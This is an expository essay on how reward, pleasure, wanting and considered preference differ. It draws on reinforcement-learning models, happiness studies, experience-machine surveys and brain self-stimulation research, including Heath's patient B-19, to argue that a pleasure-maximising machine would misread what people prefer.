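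With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, adding 10 to every reward adds 100 to the value of every action the agent could take, so the best action stays the same. But shifting all pleasure up in the same way would make a mild headache feel pleasant.

Adding a constant to every reward does matter if the agent can affect how many steps there are. Suppose a rat can leave a maze by a short route of three steps or a long route of six, and finds food worth 5 at either exit. If each step costs 1, then without discounting the short route is worth 2 and the long one −1. If 2 is added to the reward at every step, each step earns 1, so the short route is worth 8 and the long one 11, and the rat now does better by taking the long route.

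The position of the zero point can also matter during learning. An agent that starts by valuing every untried option at 0 will tend to stick with the first thing it tries if all rewards are positive, because that already looks better than the alternatives. If all rewards are negative, it will explore, because each thing it tries looks worse than the untried ones. Evolution could therefore have favoured a particular zero point, even where shifting it wouldn't change the best behaviour.

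Another reason the pleasure-maximiser needs a zero is that it might create people or let them die. Whether an extra person with a dull life raises or lowers the total depends on where zero is. If the number of people were fixed, adding 10 to everyone's score would not change which treatment gave the highest total. Brain data that show only how experiences rank against each other can't establish where zero is.

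A person's expectations may help set the zero point of pleasure, where an experience feels neither good nor bad. Many people have been disappointed by a pay rise that was smaller than they had counted on. But expectation can't be the whole explanation, because people in constant pain still mind it after it has become predictable.

### Happiness from one moment to the next

Rutledge and colleagues (2014) measured how far feelings depend on expectation. People made choices in a gambling game and regularly rated how happy they were at that moment. The formula that best fitted their ratings, as *Between Pleasure and Contentment* sets it out, was

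happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR(j) + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV(j) + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE(j)

Each sum runs over the trials j up to the current one, t. CR is a guaranteed reward that the person chose instead of gambling. EV is the average return of a gamble the person chose, and RPE is the actual result minus that average. The baseline w₀ is the person's usual mood, and the other weights determine how much each type of event affects mood. Here γ is a forgetting factor that makes older trials count for less, rather than a discount on future rewards.

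A gamble with an even chance of 10 or nothing has an EV of 5. The RPE is +5 if the player wins and −5 if the player loses. EV and RPE always add up to the amount won, so if their weights, w₂ and w₃, were equal, happiness would follow the winnings regardless of what the player expected. If w₂ were zero, happiness after a gamble would follow only the prediction error.

The effect of events in such games on people's ratings fades quickly. *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* fitted a simpler formula, based only on past rewards, and found an average forgetting factor of 0.40, which means a win has 40 per cent of its original effect one trial later and about 6 per cent after three. The formula accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in the ratings. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* uses Rutledge and colleagues' version to study depression, mainly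 through the baseline w₀, which wins and losses do not change.

The experiments also connect happiness with dopamine. According to *A link between age, affect, and predictions?*, activity in the ventral striatum predicted people's happiness ratings, and a drug that raised dopamine amplified the effect of prediction errors on happiness. Like the finding about music, this suggests that dopamine can sometimes affect how people feel. But happiness ratings don't measure liking alone, because they reflect several recent events and depend partly on other people's luck. *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016) found that unequal outcomes made people less happy on average, including when they had received more than others.

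*Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) then separated the size of a reward from the chance of getting it. Happiness depended on whether people won when they had learned to expect a loss, or lost when they had learned to expect a win. The size of the reward affected their choices but not their happiness. If this holds generally, momentary happiness cannot be r, because r increases with the size of the reward.

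Pleasure probably isn't, in general, the signal that teaches the brain what to value. Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, tested whether how pleasant an outcome feels might depend on the reward, on the prediction error, or on how the outcome compares with what another choice would have brought. Rolls gives an example that fits the reward explanation. An animal with an even chance of juice worth 1 expects 0.5 beforehand, but when the juice arrives its emotional state is worth 1. If the feeling depended on prediction error, it would be worth 0.5, the difference between the reward and what the animal expected.

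In the first of Parr and colleagues' studies, 101 people repeatedly chose between two images, each of which could win or lose them up to $5, and then saw the results for both. All three explanations were partly right, but prediction error accounted for about half of the pattern in people's feelings and reward for less than a fifth. In the second study, with 191 people, reward accounted for about 70 per cent and prediction error for only 4 per cent. The games and the questions both differed slightly between the studies. The first group rated their general mood, while the second rated how a particular image or result made them feel. A pleasure-maximiser that relied on what people say would pursue different things depending on how it phrased the question.

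Parr and colleagues also asked whether feelings teach people what to choose. A third study, with 421 people, separated feelings from winnings. Each trial began with a box showing a gain or loss of $2. The player then chose an image, and had an even chance of getting either the amount in the box or the image's own result, which was at most 5 cents either way. Players felt better about the same few cents after escaping a $2 loss than after missing a $2 gain. They later preferred images that had made them feel better, beyond any preference for images that had paid more. The effect of past feelings was, if anything, larger than the effect of past payments.

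Compared with the rat experiments, this is more direct evidence that felt pleasure teaches people what to value. But the box changed people's feelings by changing what they expected, so it also changed their prediction errors. If an error signal trained choices directly and also happened to make people feel good, people would show the same preference for the relieving image. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change the feeling without changing the error.

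### Desire that no learned value predicts

All these accounts assume that what an animal wants follows from some value it has learned or can estimate. *Separating desire from prediction of outcome value* (Berridge, 2023) rejects this assumption. Berridge argues that desire has its own brain mechanisms, so an animal can want things it remembers or predicts to be bad. His two examples are the lever that attracted rats short of salt and the electrified rod that other rats kept touching while light stimulated their amygdalas. He grants that people usually want what they expect to like, so reliably that some researchers define desire as the prediction of gain.

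Two findings suggest that the rats in the rod experiment did not learn to value the rod simply because the light that came with it was pleasant. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, let rats turn on the light without a rod. In one of several groups, the light stimulated only amygdala neurons with D1 receptors, a type of dopamine receptor, and about 40 per cent of the rats made no effort to get it. Yet when the light accompanied the rod, those rats touched the rod about 14 times a day, compared with 17 for the rest of their group. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, found that the same kind of stimulation made rats more defensive when it accompanied fear learning, which a simply pleasant signal should not have done.

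Nguyen and Berridge also switched off the light on the fourth day. Rats in the D1 group, which had been taking about 14 shocks a day, took two that day and more than 11 when the light came back on the fifth. The sudden changes suggest the attraction depended on the state of the brain at that moment and not on a stored value. They aren't conclusive, because the rats might instead have learned to stay away after one or two shocks without the light. The rats that wouldn't work for the light alone are harder to explain by learning from pleasure.

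Byrnes, Dayan, and Keramati and Gutkin could all accept that an amygdala under artificial stimulation doesn't behave as it evolved to. The salt lever is harder for them to explain because salt hunger is natural, though a homeostatic learner that knew the lever meant salt might approach it too. Neither example refutes the idea that pleasure helps to teach value in ordinary life. But they suggest that a machine with an exact record of how much pleasure everything had given a person could still be wrong about what that person would pursue next.

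## What human preferences rest on

Step 3 of the drip argument claims that human preferences rest on the brain's reward signal. Whether this is true depends on what a preference is and how it differs from the urges and choices that usually go with it. Even a perfect prediction of what people will pursue might not show what they prefer.

### An urge, a choice and a considered preference

Suppose Owen gave up heroin a year ago and wants to stay off it. On his way home he passes the flat where he used to buy it, and he feels a strong pull towards the door. This pull is wanting, triggered by a cue, and it may fade by the next corner. Whether he goes in or walks on is his choice. His considered preference is to live without heroin, and preferably without the craving. He had this preference before he reached the flat and may still have it while he is paying the dealer. In 1971 the philosopher Harry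 Frankfurt described a similar figure, the unwilling addict, when he argued that people have desires about their own desires.

A machine that maximised wanting would serve Owen no better than one that maximised pleasure. It could fill his street with reminders of heroin, or give him a drug that made each reminder more powerful, without ever letting him have heroin. A machine that aimed to satisfy his wanting could strengthen the craving and then supply the heroin. A pleasure-maximiser would also give him heroin, unless it had something more pleasant. None of these goals would require finding out which life he would choose.

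Philosophers who think a good life consists in getting what you want have a similar problem, because they must decide which wants count. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes two senses of wanting something, which are being disposed to try to get it and being genuinely attracted to it. Counting only the second would exclude a craving that moves Owen without appealing to him. But heroin may well appeal to him, sometimes intensely, and he could still prefer a life without it.

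Considered preferences are harder to measure than urges or choices. Owen might sincerely say one thing in withdrawal and another a month later, and somebody has to decide which answer reflects better information and calmer thought. But a machine's designers can't avoid this by measuring choices instead, because people sometimes choose what they would reject if they understood the options clearly.

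### Choosing more pain

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish two meanings of the economist's word "utility". *Decision utility* is the weight that an outcome has in a person's choices. *Experienced utility* is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through, which is roughly what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by utility in 1789. The paper's example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock and has no preference between the toasters, so their decision utility is equal even though the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

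People with normal memories make similar mistakes. In an experiment that Kahneman and others published in 1993, 32 people held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds and then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the experimenter secretly let the water warm to 15°C. Half of them did the short trial first. The experimenter later told them they would have to repeat one of the trials and let them choose which.

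The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus more, yet 69 per cent chose to repeat it. The choice depended on whether the pain had eased at the end. Of the 21 people whose discomfort clearly fell during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, compared with only five of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment with 37 new people who did not rate their pain as it happened, 65 per cent chose the long trial.

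Kahneman and colleagues' explanation is that people remember an episode as roughly as bad as the average of its worst moment and its end, almost regardless of how long it lasted. The 21 people whose pain eased rated it at 8.5 on average after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90, on a scale from 0 to 14. If 8.5 was also the worst moment, the remembered pain would be 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45 for the long one. The long trial therefore seems milder, although it caused more pain in total.

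These people did not have a considered preference for more pain. They all took their hands out of the water as soon as they could, and most correctly said which trial had lasted longer. In unpublished experiments, people who saw descriptions of both trials side by side almost always chose the short one. A machine that followed the choices people made from memory would have given them 30 more seconds of pain, which they would have declined if they had compared the two trials this way.

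Doctors have already used this effect on patients. In a trial of 682 people having a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube), doctors left the tube in place for about a minute longer in half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable but, for many patients, less painful than the moments before it, and these patients remembered the whole procedure as less bad. The aim was to make them more willing to have another examination if they needed one. A machine that maximised remembered pleasure could do the same on a larger scale by making the last week of every bad year pleasant.

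The pleasure-maximiser's goal is closer to what Kahneman and colleagues call *total utility*. They show that this total must be a sum over time of the pleasure or pain at each moment, suitably scaled, under three assumptions: time that is neither good nor bad adds nothing, making a moment more pleasant never makes the whole worse, and replacing one stretch with a better one always improves the whole. They suspect that some addicts who don't regret their addiction remember the intense pleasure and overlook how long the milder misery lasted. They write that total utility applies only where a separate value judgement has already made experience what matters, and they do not claim that everyone should maximise it.

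### What a desire is

The cold-water experiment shows that people's choices can differ from what they would prefer, but it doesn't show what their preferences are based on. Bentham thought that pleasure and pain govern everything people do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists, economists and philosophers widely accepted this kind of explanation in the nineteenth century but widely rejected it in the twentieth.

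Carolyn Morillo tried to revive it with brain research in *The Reward Event and Motivation* (1990). Her argument comes to roughly this:

1. Whatever people do, they do in the end for the sake of something that motivates them by itself.
2. In the brain, that something is the *reward event*, an activity that food, sex and electrodes can all produce.
3. The reward event is pleasure.

Morillo concluded that pleasure is the final motive for every action, and presented this as a bet on how the science would turn out. Experiments have counted against it. If the reward event is dopamine activity, as many researchers thought at the time, premise 3 is doubtful, because rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant regions still liked sugar. If it is activity in the hedonic hotspots, premise 3 may survive, but premise 2 doesn't fit the rats that kept returning to a rod that shocked them.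 Morillo could reply that a rat under artificial stimulation isn't acting for the sake of anything. It is harder to say that about Owen if he crosses the city and borrows money to buy heroin that he doesn't expect to enjoy.

Timothy Schroeder also starts from the brain's reward system, but in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about pleasure. He observes that desire usually has three effects: people act to get what they desire, they feel pleased when they get it, and getting it works as a reward from which they learn. He argues that reward is the most basic of the three, because the brain's reward system influences both action and pleasure. On his theory, to desire something for its own sake is to have a brain that treats the thought or perception of it as a reward for the purposes of learning. Pleasure is then a sign of desire, because it represents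 a person's desires as doing better than expected. This representation can be false, since a drug could make someone feel that things were going wonderfully when none of their desires had been satisfied, much as pressing on a closed eye produces light that isn't there.

Schroeder's theory explains the mice that learned to prefer sugar they could not taste better than Morillo's does. On his theory, the mice desired the sugar because their brains treated it as a reward, whether or not anything felt pleasant. The theory has more difficulty explaining why rats still liked sugar after losing their dopamine, since Schroeder identifies the learning signal with dopamine and treats it as a normal cause of pleasure. It also has difficulty explaining the rats' attraction to the shock rod, which seemed to depend on the light and not on learning. Schroeder could say that the light produced motivation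 without desire. That seems reasonable, but then we can't tell how much a person desires something from the strength of their urges, even on a theory that defines desire by reward.

Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who works closely with cognitive science, gives the central role to *valence*, the pleasant or unpleasant side of every feeling. He argues that when people decide what to do, they imagine their options, and the brain's valuation networks respond to each with some pleasure or displeasure. This response attaches to the imagined option and makes it look good or bad. *Pleasure and Desire*, his summary of part of his 2025 book, concludes that a desire is this kind of representation of an action or outcome, "with pleasure built into it". He adds that desires also include an automatic urge to move, which the same appraisal of the situation produces separately.

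This separate urge lets Carruthers account for wanting without liking. In his view, the urge affects decisions only indirectly, through the effort and unpleasantness of resisting it. Owen might therefore go into the flat to end the struggle. But the cocaine users who kept choosing a dose too small for them to notice had no obvious struggle to escape.

A further difficulty is that addicts plan how to get drugs. *Liking versus Wanting*, a paper its author abandoned because it overlapped with earlier work by Richard Holton and Kent Berridge, concludes that people can acquire a goal directly, without first imagining the outcome and finding it good. It argues that habit doesn't explain the addict's motivation. Habits consist of familiar movements that people can usually interrupt without distress, whereas an addict who can't inject a drug will readily snort it instead and becomes upset if he can't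 get it at all. The motivation also differs from the impulse to run from a bear, which doesn't normally lead to hours of careful preparation. A milder example is someone who resolves to play one last game of solitaire, loses, and finds himself playing another, although he is bored and would be glad to get back to work. If this is right, valence explains many decisions but not all of them, which is consistent with Carruthers calling its role in decisions "near-ubiquitous".

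In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Declan Smithies goes further than Carruthers and reduces desire entirely to pleasure and displeasure. He holds that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when you imagine it, or displeasure when you imagine its absence. His example is Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, who loves Demetrius but knows that he doesn't love her. She can take pleasure only in the love she imagines, and on Smithies's view this is her desire.

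One of Smithies's arguments starts from the premise that desiring something for its own sake gives a person some reason to pursue it, while merely being moved to act does not. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good in it. This man is strongly motivated, but his behaviour is pointless even from his own point of view. Smithies concludes that desire must be something other than motivation. He thinks the man lacks any pleasure in the thought of a radio being on. Such pleasure would present the radio's being on as good, and so give him at least a weak reason to turn it on.

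Smithies applies this to Berridge's rats. When extra dopamine drives a rat to eat food it seems to find disgusting, the rat is probably like Quinn's man, motivated without desiring anything. The salt lever also fits his theory, because the rats' liking reactions to it could show pleasure in the prospect of salt, if rats can imagine salt.

The theory survives these experiments partly because it doesn't count pursuit without pleasure as desire, so no experiment on pursuit could refute it. This definition also limits how far the theory applies to preference, most clearly when a person does his duty and takes no pleasure even in the thought of it. Smithies says that such a person has no desire to do his duty and acts from the belief that it is right. But he might still choose to do it if he were informed and had reflected on it. So even if all desire reduces to pleasure, considered preference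 may not.

### The cause of a preference and its object

The claim that preferences "rest on" reward can mean either that reward produced them or that they are preferences for reward. Step 3 of the drip argument depends on the second meaning, but the brain research at best supports the first.

Suppose Anna cares about her friends because, as a child, she felt good whenever she cheered one up. Her friend Ben is now seriously ill. Anna can choose either a treatment that would cure Ben in a distant country without her ever hearing of it, or a pill that would make her believe he has recovered and feel delighted. She should choose the pill if she wants her own pleasure, and the treatment if she wants Ben to get well. Her childhood doesn't settle which she wants, because the same rewards could have produced either preference. Likewise, training the hospital robot with reward could give it a goal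 other than reward.

Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, makes a related distinction between what causes a pleasure and what the pleasure is about. If solar flares somehow made him feel good, he would not thereby take pleasure in them, because that requires a pleasant experience that represents them. He argues that when people are disposed to take pleasure in something, the thing itself is good for them, in addition to the pleasure. In his example, a beginner violinist is thrilled by the idea of an attentive audience, but is so absorbed in playing that she never finds out whether anyone listened. Pallies thinks her life goes better if people did listen, although she feels the same either way. Committed hedonists, who count only experiences as good, will deny this, so the example can't refute them. But if Pallies is right, a pleasure-maximiser would leave out part of what is good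 for people.

In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) defends a similar point with evidence about the brain. Some philosophers hold that valence works as a command about experience, either "more of this!" or "less of this!". Carruthers points out that if every decision rested on such commands, people would always be trying to secure certain experiences for themselves. He argues instead that pleasure represents its object as good, roughly as vision represents an object as red. Anna's pleasure at the thought of Ben's recovery would then be about Ben.

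Carruthers argues that commands to seek an experience should involve brain regions that prepare actions or maintain goals, but the signals for pleasure appear mainly in the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex. He also points out that people stare at gruesome accidents. If the horror were a command to have less of the experience, they should look away, but staring makes sense if the horror represents the accident as bad, because something bad may be important. Neither argument is decisive, since such commands might arise in unexpected brain regions and curiosity might keep people looking despite the horror. But the view that these feelings represent things as good or bad is at least as well supported, and according to the publisher's description of his 2024 book, *Human Motives*, Carruthers thinks it leaves room for real altruism.

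Aydede (2018), in *Sensory versus Core Affect*, asks what pleasure is for if it can occur without motivation, and tentatively suggests that it teaches an animal what to want. On that view, a pleasant taste teaches the animal to want the food. Wanting only the pleasant feeling would be different, and harder to act on.

So step 3 does not follow even if every human preference began with a reward. My belief that it is raining rests on signals from my eyes, but tampering with those signals would not make it rain. Likewise, a machine could reproduce the delight Anna would feel at good news while Ben stayed ill.

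### Electrodes and experience machines

Philosophers have long used imaginary devices to test whether people want anything besides pleasant experience. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian who thought that the right action is the one with the best consequences, discussed one in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with Bernard Williams. Drawing on experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains, he imagined a future in which people work a few hours a week and spend much of the rest using a switch to send current into their pleasure centres.

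Most people recoil from the electrode operator's life, and Smart did too, although he found it hard to say what was wrong with it. The operator is contented and enjoys himself. Smart suggested that calling someone happy also expresses approval of that kind of life. We hesitate to call the operator happy because we don't now want to become like him, even though we would be quite content if we did. A person can therefore, after reflection, prefer to avoid a future that they would enjoy and would not wish to leave once there.

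Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), removes the monotony of the switch. A person floats in a tank with electrodes in the brain and has whatever experiences they chose beforehand, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While inside, they don't know they are in the tank. Every two years they come out briefly to choose the next two years. Other people can use machines too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. Nozick thought we would refuse because we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. He also thought we want to be a certain kind of person and to be in contact with a reality that people have not made up.

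If he was right, many preferences are about things outside the mind, as Anna's is. But people might instead refuse because they distrust the machine or are attached to the life they already have. The second possibility is the *status quo* objection. People tend to prefer whatever they have now, so if they refuse to swap their real life for an artificial one, we can't tell whether they prefer reality or just prefer to keep the life they have.

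In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine that an official comes to their door and tells them they have spent their lives connected to an experience machine by mistake. They can return to their real life, or stay connected and forget the conversation. He varied what the official told them about their real life.

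| Real life outside the machine | Would stay connected | Would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| Not described as better or worse | 46% | 54% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

If contact with reality outweighed everything else, nearly everyone would have left in all three versions. The objection therefore has some force, and part of the usual refusal probably comes from attachment to a familiar life. But the results count just as much against the view that people care only about pleasure. Half of the students declined to become a rich artist, which most people would presumably expect to be pleasant. They may have wanted to keep their friends, work or memories, which are also things other than pleasure. Calling such an attachment a bias assumes that it would not survive reflection, and the survey did not test that.

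In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers tried to remove the influence of the status quo from Nozick's thought experiment. When he gave people a version of Nozick's original story, 84 per cent chose reality, some for reasons the story rules out, such as a fear that the machine would break down. In his revised version, people chose for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither option was more familiar. The stranger had enjoyed his time in the machine much more, and people split almost evenly between the machine and reality.

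The change from 84 per cent to about half may not be due to the status quo alone, because people also choose differently for strangers than for themselves. Someone who would refuse the machine might still think it wrong to impose that preference on a man who had been miserable in reality. The surveys don't show how many people value reality for its own sake, but they don't support Nozick's assumption that almost everyone does.

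The life offered in both surveys is also much more attractive than the one in the drip scenario. The machine provides novels, friendships and achievements, or perfect imitations of them, so a person who accepts it may care about those experiences and not just about how pleasant they are. Smart's electrode operator, who has pleasure and little else, is closer to the drip scenario, but neither survey included his life as an option.

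## What electrical stimulation of the brain does to pleasure and desire

Smart could stipulate that his electrode operator enjoys himself, but the rats that gave him the idea showed only that they would work to receive current. They could not report how it felt. Researchers call it *self-stimulation* when an animal or person repeatedly triggers an electrode in its own brain. A few people have also done this, and their doctors recorded some of what they said.

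### A misplaced electrode

The discovery was partly a surgical accident, according to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015). James Olds was a psychologist with little training in brain research when he came to Montreal in the early 1950s. Peter Milner, a graduate student, taught him to implant electrodes, and they planned to study part of the midbrain. Olds's first electrode ended up far in front of its target. He let the rat wander on a table top and noticed that it kept returning to a particular corner if he switched on the current whenever it was there. When he switched on the current in another place instead, the rat came to prefer that place. The rat died before they finished testing it, and they could not recover its brain, but an X-ray suggested that the electrode was in or near the septal area, just above the hypothalamus.

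Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, then tested 15 rats with electrodes in various places. Pressing a lever sent current into the rat's brain for part of each session and did nothing for the rest. As NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains, they scored the percentage of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. These are some of the scores, as SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* reproduces them:

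| Electrode site | Rats | Score with current | Score without current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate area | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The two rats in the last row never pressed while the lever was live, so the current there was probably unpleasant.

Olds and Milner concluded that stimulation at many sites is rewarding, by which they meant that an animal will stimulate itself there often and for a long time if it can. They thought the septal current might control behaviour more strongly than any reward used in earlier experiments. Their definition of reward did not include feeling, but Norgren notes that psychologists at the time took reward to mean pleasure, and Olds himself titled a 1956 magazine article "Pleasure centers in the brain".

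### What the 1954 paper did not find

Textbooks often merge Olds and Milner's 1954 paper with later ones. For example, the caption to Macmillan's *Olds and Milner experiment* describes rats pressing a lever thousands of times an hour for current to the hypothalamus. In the 1954 paper, the most consistent results came from the septal area, and the scores can't establish that rats pressed thousands of times an hour. A rat could have scored 75 per cent with only 90 presses an hour.

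*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports the famous rates of lever pressing. Rats with electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus often pressed about 5,000 times an hour, and some with electrodes in part of the midbrain reached 7,000. A rat with an electrode just below the septal area pressed about 750 times an hour.

In the 1954 septal experiment, sessions lasted a few hours and the rats ate normally between them, although a French teaching sheet from ENS Lyon says the rat no longer took time to eat. Later researchers did report rats that chose current over food until they starved. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* claims to refute the idea behind these reports. In that study, researchers continuously stimulated rats' medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, for up to six weeks. The rats lost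 weight at first, but their weight stabilised within three weeks and then rose.

This shows that the current doesn't take away a rat's hunger or ruin its health. It doesn't refute the earlier reports of starvation, because those rats had to choose between eating and receiving the current, while these rats received it whatever they did.

### How hard rats work for current

Olds at first suspected that the small box was just making the rats press compulsively. To test this, he put the lever at the end of a maze. Hungry rats learned to run to it almost as fast as other hungry rats learned to run to food. Their first run took more than 100 seconds on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. Before each of those later runs, they had received no current since the day before, so they must have remembered where to get it and set off for it.

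He also let rats stimulate themselves three times at one lever, then made them cross a grid that shocked their feet to get three more at another lever. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks for this stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal.

Whether rats stopped pressing a lever for brain stimulation depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. A rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times whether it had the lever for one hour a day or 24. Rømer Thomsen and colleagues list brain stimulation that directly activates dopamine systems among the few rewards that may have little or no satiety phase. If they are right, the current may just have bypassed whatever normally ends the pursuit of a reward, so the rats that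 kept pressing weren't necessarily getting the most pleasure.

Recent stimulation also makes a rat more eager for the next pulse. *Dopamine and Beyond* calls this the priming effect and describes a rat working for current to the medial forebrain bundle as a "mirror image of depression", because it pursues the current with so much energy and anticipation. A rat could press thousands of times because each pulse feels wonderful, or because each pulse renews its urge for another. The maze results show that priming doesn't fully explain the behavior, but a rat would run the maze whether it remembered the pleasure or the urge.

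### Eating more without liking it more

Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus can also make a rat eat when it isn't hungry. Electricity excites passing fibres as well as the neurons at the site, so Urstadt and Berridge used light to activate only the local neurons. *Introducing the PLOS ONE Collection on the neuroscience of reward* reports that they induced eating most effectively in the hypothalamus's tuberal region, and that repeated stimulation there also became more effective at getting the animals to work for it.

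If the current makes these rats eat by making food taste better, it should also increase their liking reactions. Berridge and Valenstein (1991) tested this in *What Psychological Process Mediates Feeding Evoked by Electrical Stimulation of the Lateral Hypothalamus?* They gave the taste reactivity test, with the current on and off, to rats that reliably ate when stimulated. The current did not increase liking reactions to sugar and, if anything, made the rats show more disgust.

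So the same stimulation can make an animal pursue food and work for more current without making food any more pleasant. This is strong evidence against the old assumption that these electrodes amplify pleasure. The current might still be pleasant in itself without improving the taste of food, and researchers can at least ask people how it feels.

### Heath's patients

In the 1950s the psychiatrist Robert Heath, at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in the brains of patients in institutions. In 1972 he reported on a patient he called B-19, a 24-year-old gay man who had epilepsy and had repeatedly been in hospital for suicidal depression. One electrode was in the septal region. In three sessions of three hours each, B-19 used a device he carried to stimulate himself 1,200, 1,500 (about once every seven seconds) and 900 times.

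Heath wrote that B-19 reported feelings of pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal. Heath also described an "almost overwhelming euphoria". When the staff took the device away, B-19 protested and pleaded to use it a few more times.

Heath was trying to make B-19 heterosexual. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) recounts how he used the stimulation to encourage B-19 to have sex with a female prostitute. Heath considered the result a success. He seriously wronged B-19 by treating his sexuality as a disease, using control over his feelings to try to remove it, and turning a sexual encounter into an experimental measurement. B-19 reportedly consented, but he was a suicidal psychiatric patient who depended on Heath for treatment, so it would have been hard for him to refuse. The experiment was also poor evidence for Heath's claim, because it had no comparison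 and only one subject, who knew what Heath hoped to see.

Heath had already concluded from two patients, described in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), that people will stimulate some brain regions at high rates for reasons other than pleasure. One patient pressed most often for current to a site in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The stimulation made him feel that he was about to recall a memory, and he kept pressing to bring it into focus, though he could never quite grasp it.

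### A woman treated for pain

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes the best-documented compulsive case, a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to treat chronic pain. The electrode was on the right side of her thalamus, in a nucleus that relays sensations from the body. Soon after the implantation, she discovered that it also produced erotic sensations.

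She got the strongest effect by leaving the current on at 75 per cent of its maximum and adding short bursts at full strength. This made her very aroused but did not bring her to orgasm. At the worst stage she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to try to increase the current. At times she begged others to limit her access to it, but she soon demanded it back each time. Over two years, the compulsive use came with attacks of anxiety, a sense of unreality, excessive drinking of water and almost complete inactivity.

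Chemical Mind's *The Erotic Button* reports that she called the experience "pleasant discomfort", and that the pain relief wore off after a few months while her need for stimulation grew. This retelling puts the electrode on the wrong side. There is no public record of whether she recovered.

While the current was on, it aroused her, but it also weakened and numbed the left side of her body, worsened her verbal abilities and raised her stress hormones, though it improved her visual and spatial abilities. Chemical Mind reports that her memory score fell from about 96 to 64 over three years. The electrode may not have caused all of that decline, since she also had severe pain and a history of methadone treatment and alcohol abuse.

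Her pleas for someone to take the device away look like a considered preference against using it, while her demands to have it back look like wanting. Owen might similarly ask a friend to hold his money and then shout at the friend to return it. It is harder to say how much she liked the current. "Pleasant discomfort" doesn't mean that she felt no pleasure, contrary to what Chemical Mind claims, but it is a weak description of something she gave up two years of her life to.

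### Pleasure or only wanting

Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, suggest that the classic "pleasure electrodes" may have produced mostly wanting, and perhaps no pleasure. Each pulse would make the next more attractive, so a person would keep pressing without ever feeling satisfied. This fits Portenoy's patient well, and it explains why the rats ate more without liking their food more. It also fits a finding Berridge cites, that when ordinary people take L-DOPA, their dopamine surges but they don't rate their feelings as more pleasant.

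B-19 is a less convincing example. Defenders of the wanting account can point out that a patient who wanted the stimulation would plead for more, and that "euphoria" was Heath's word. But Heath also listed pleasure among the feelings that B-19 reported. Discounting this means assuming that Heath misreported his patient or that B-19 mistook strong desire for pleasure. Either is possible, given how much Heath wanted the experiment to work, but there is no direct evidence for either.

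Stimulation had similar effects in other patients. In *Physical Control of the Mind*, the physiologist José Delgado describes 23 people with schizophrenia who became more alert under septal stimulation and sometimes felt euphoria or pleasure. Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who found that switching his electrode on and off gave him a "morphine like" sensation, which he grew fond of. His electrode was in the subthalamic nucleus, a common target of *deep brain stimulation*, in which an implanted device sends regular pulses to treat an illness. *Mirthful Laughter Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Stimulation* (Krack and colleagues, 2001) reports that stimulating the same nucleus made two patients laugh.

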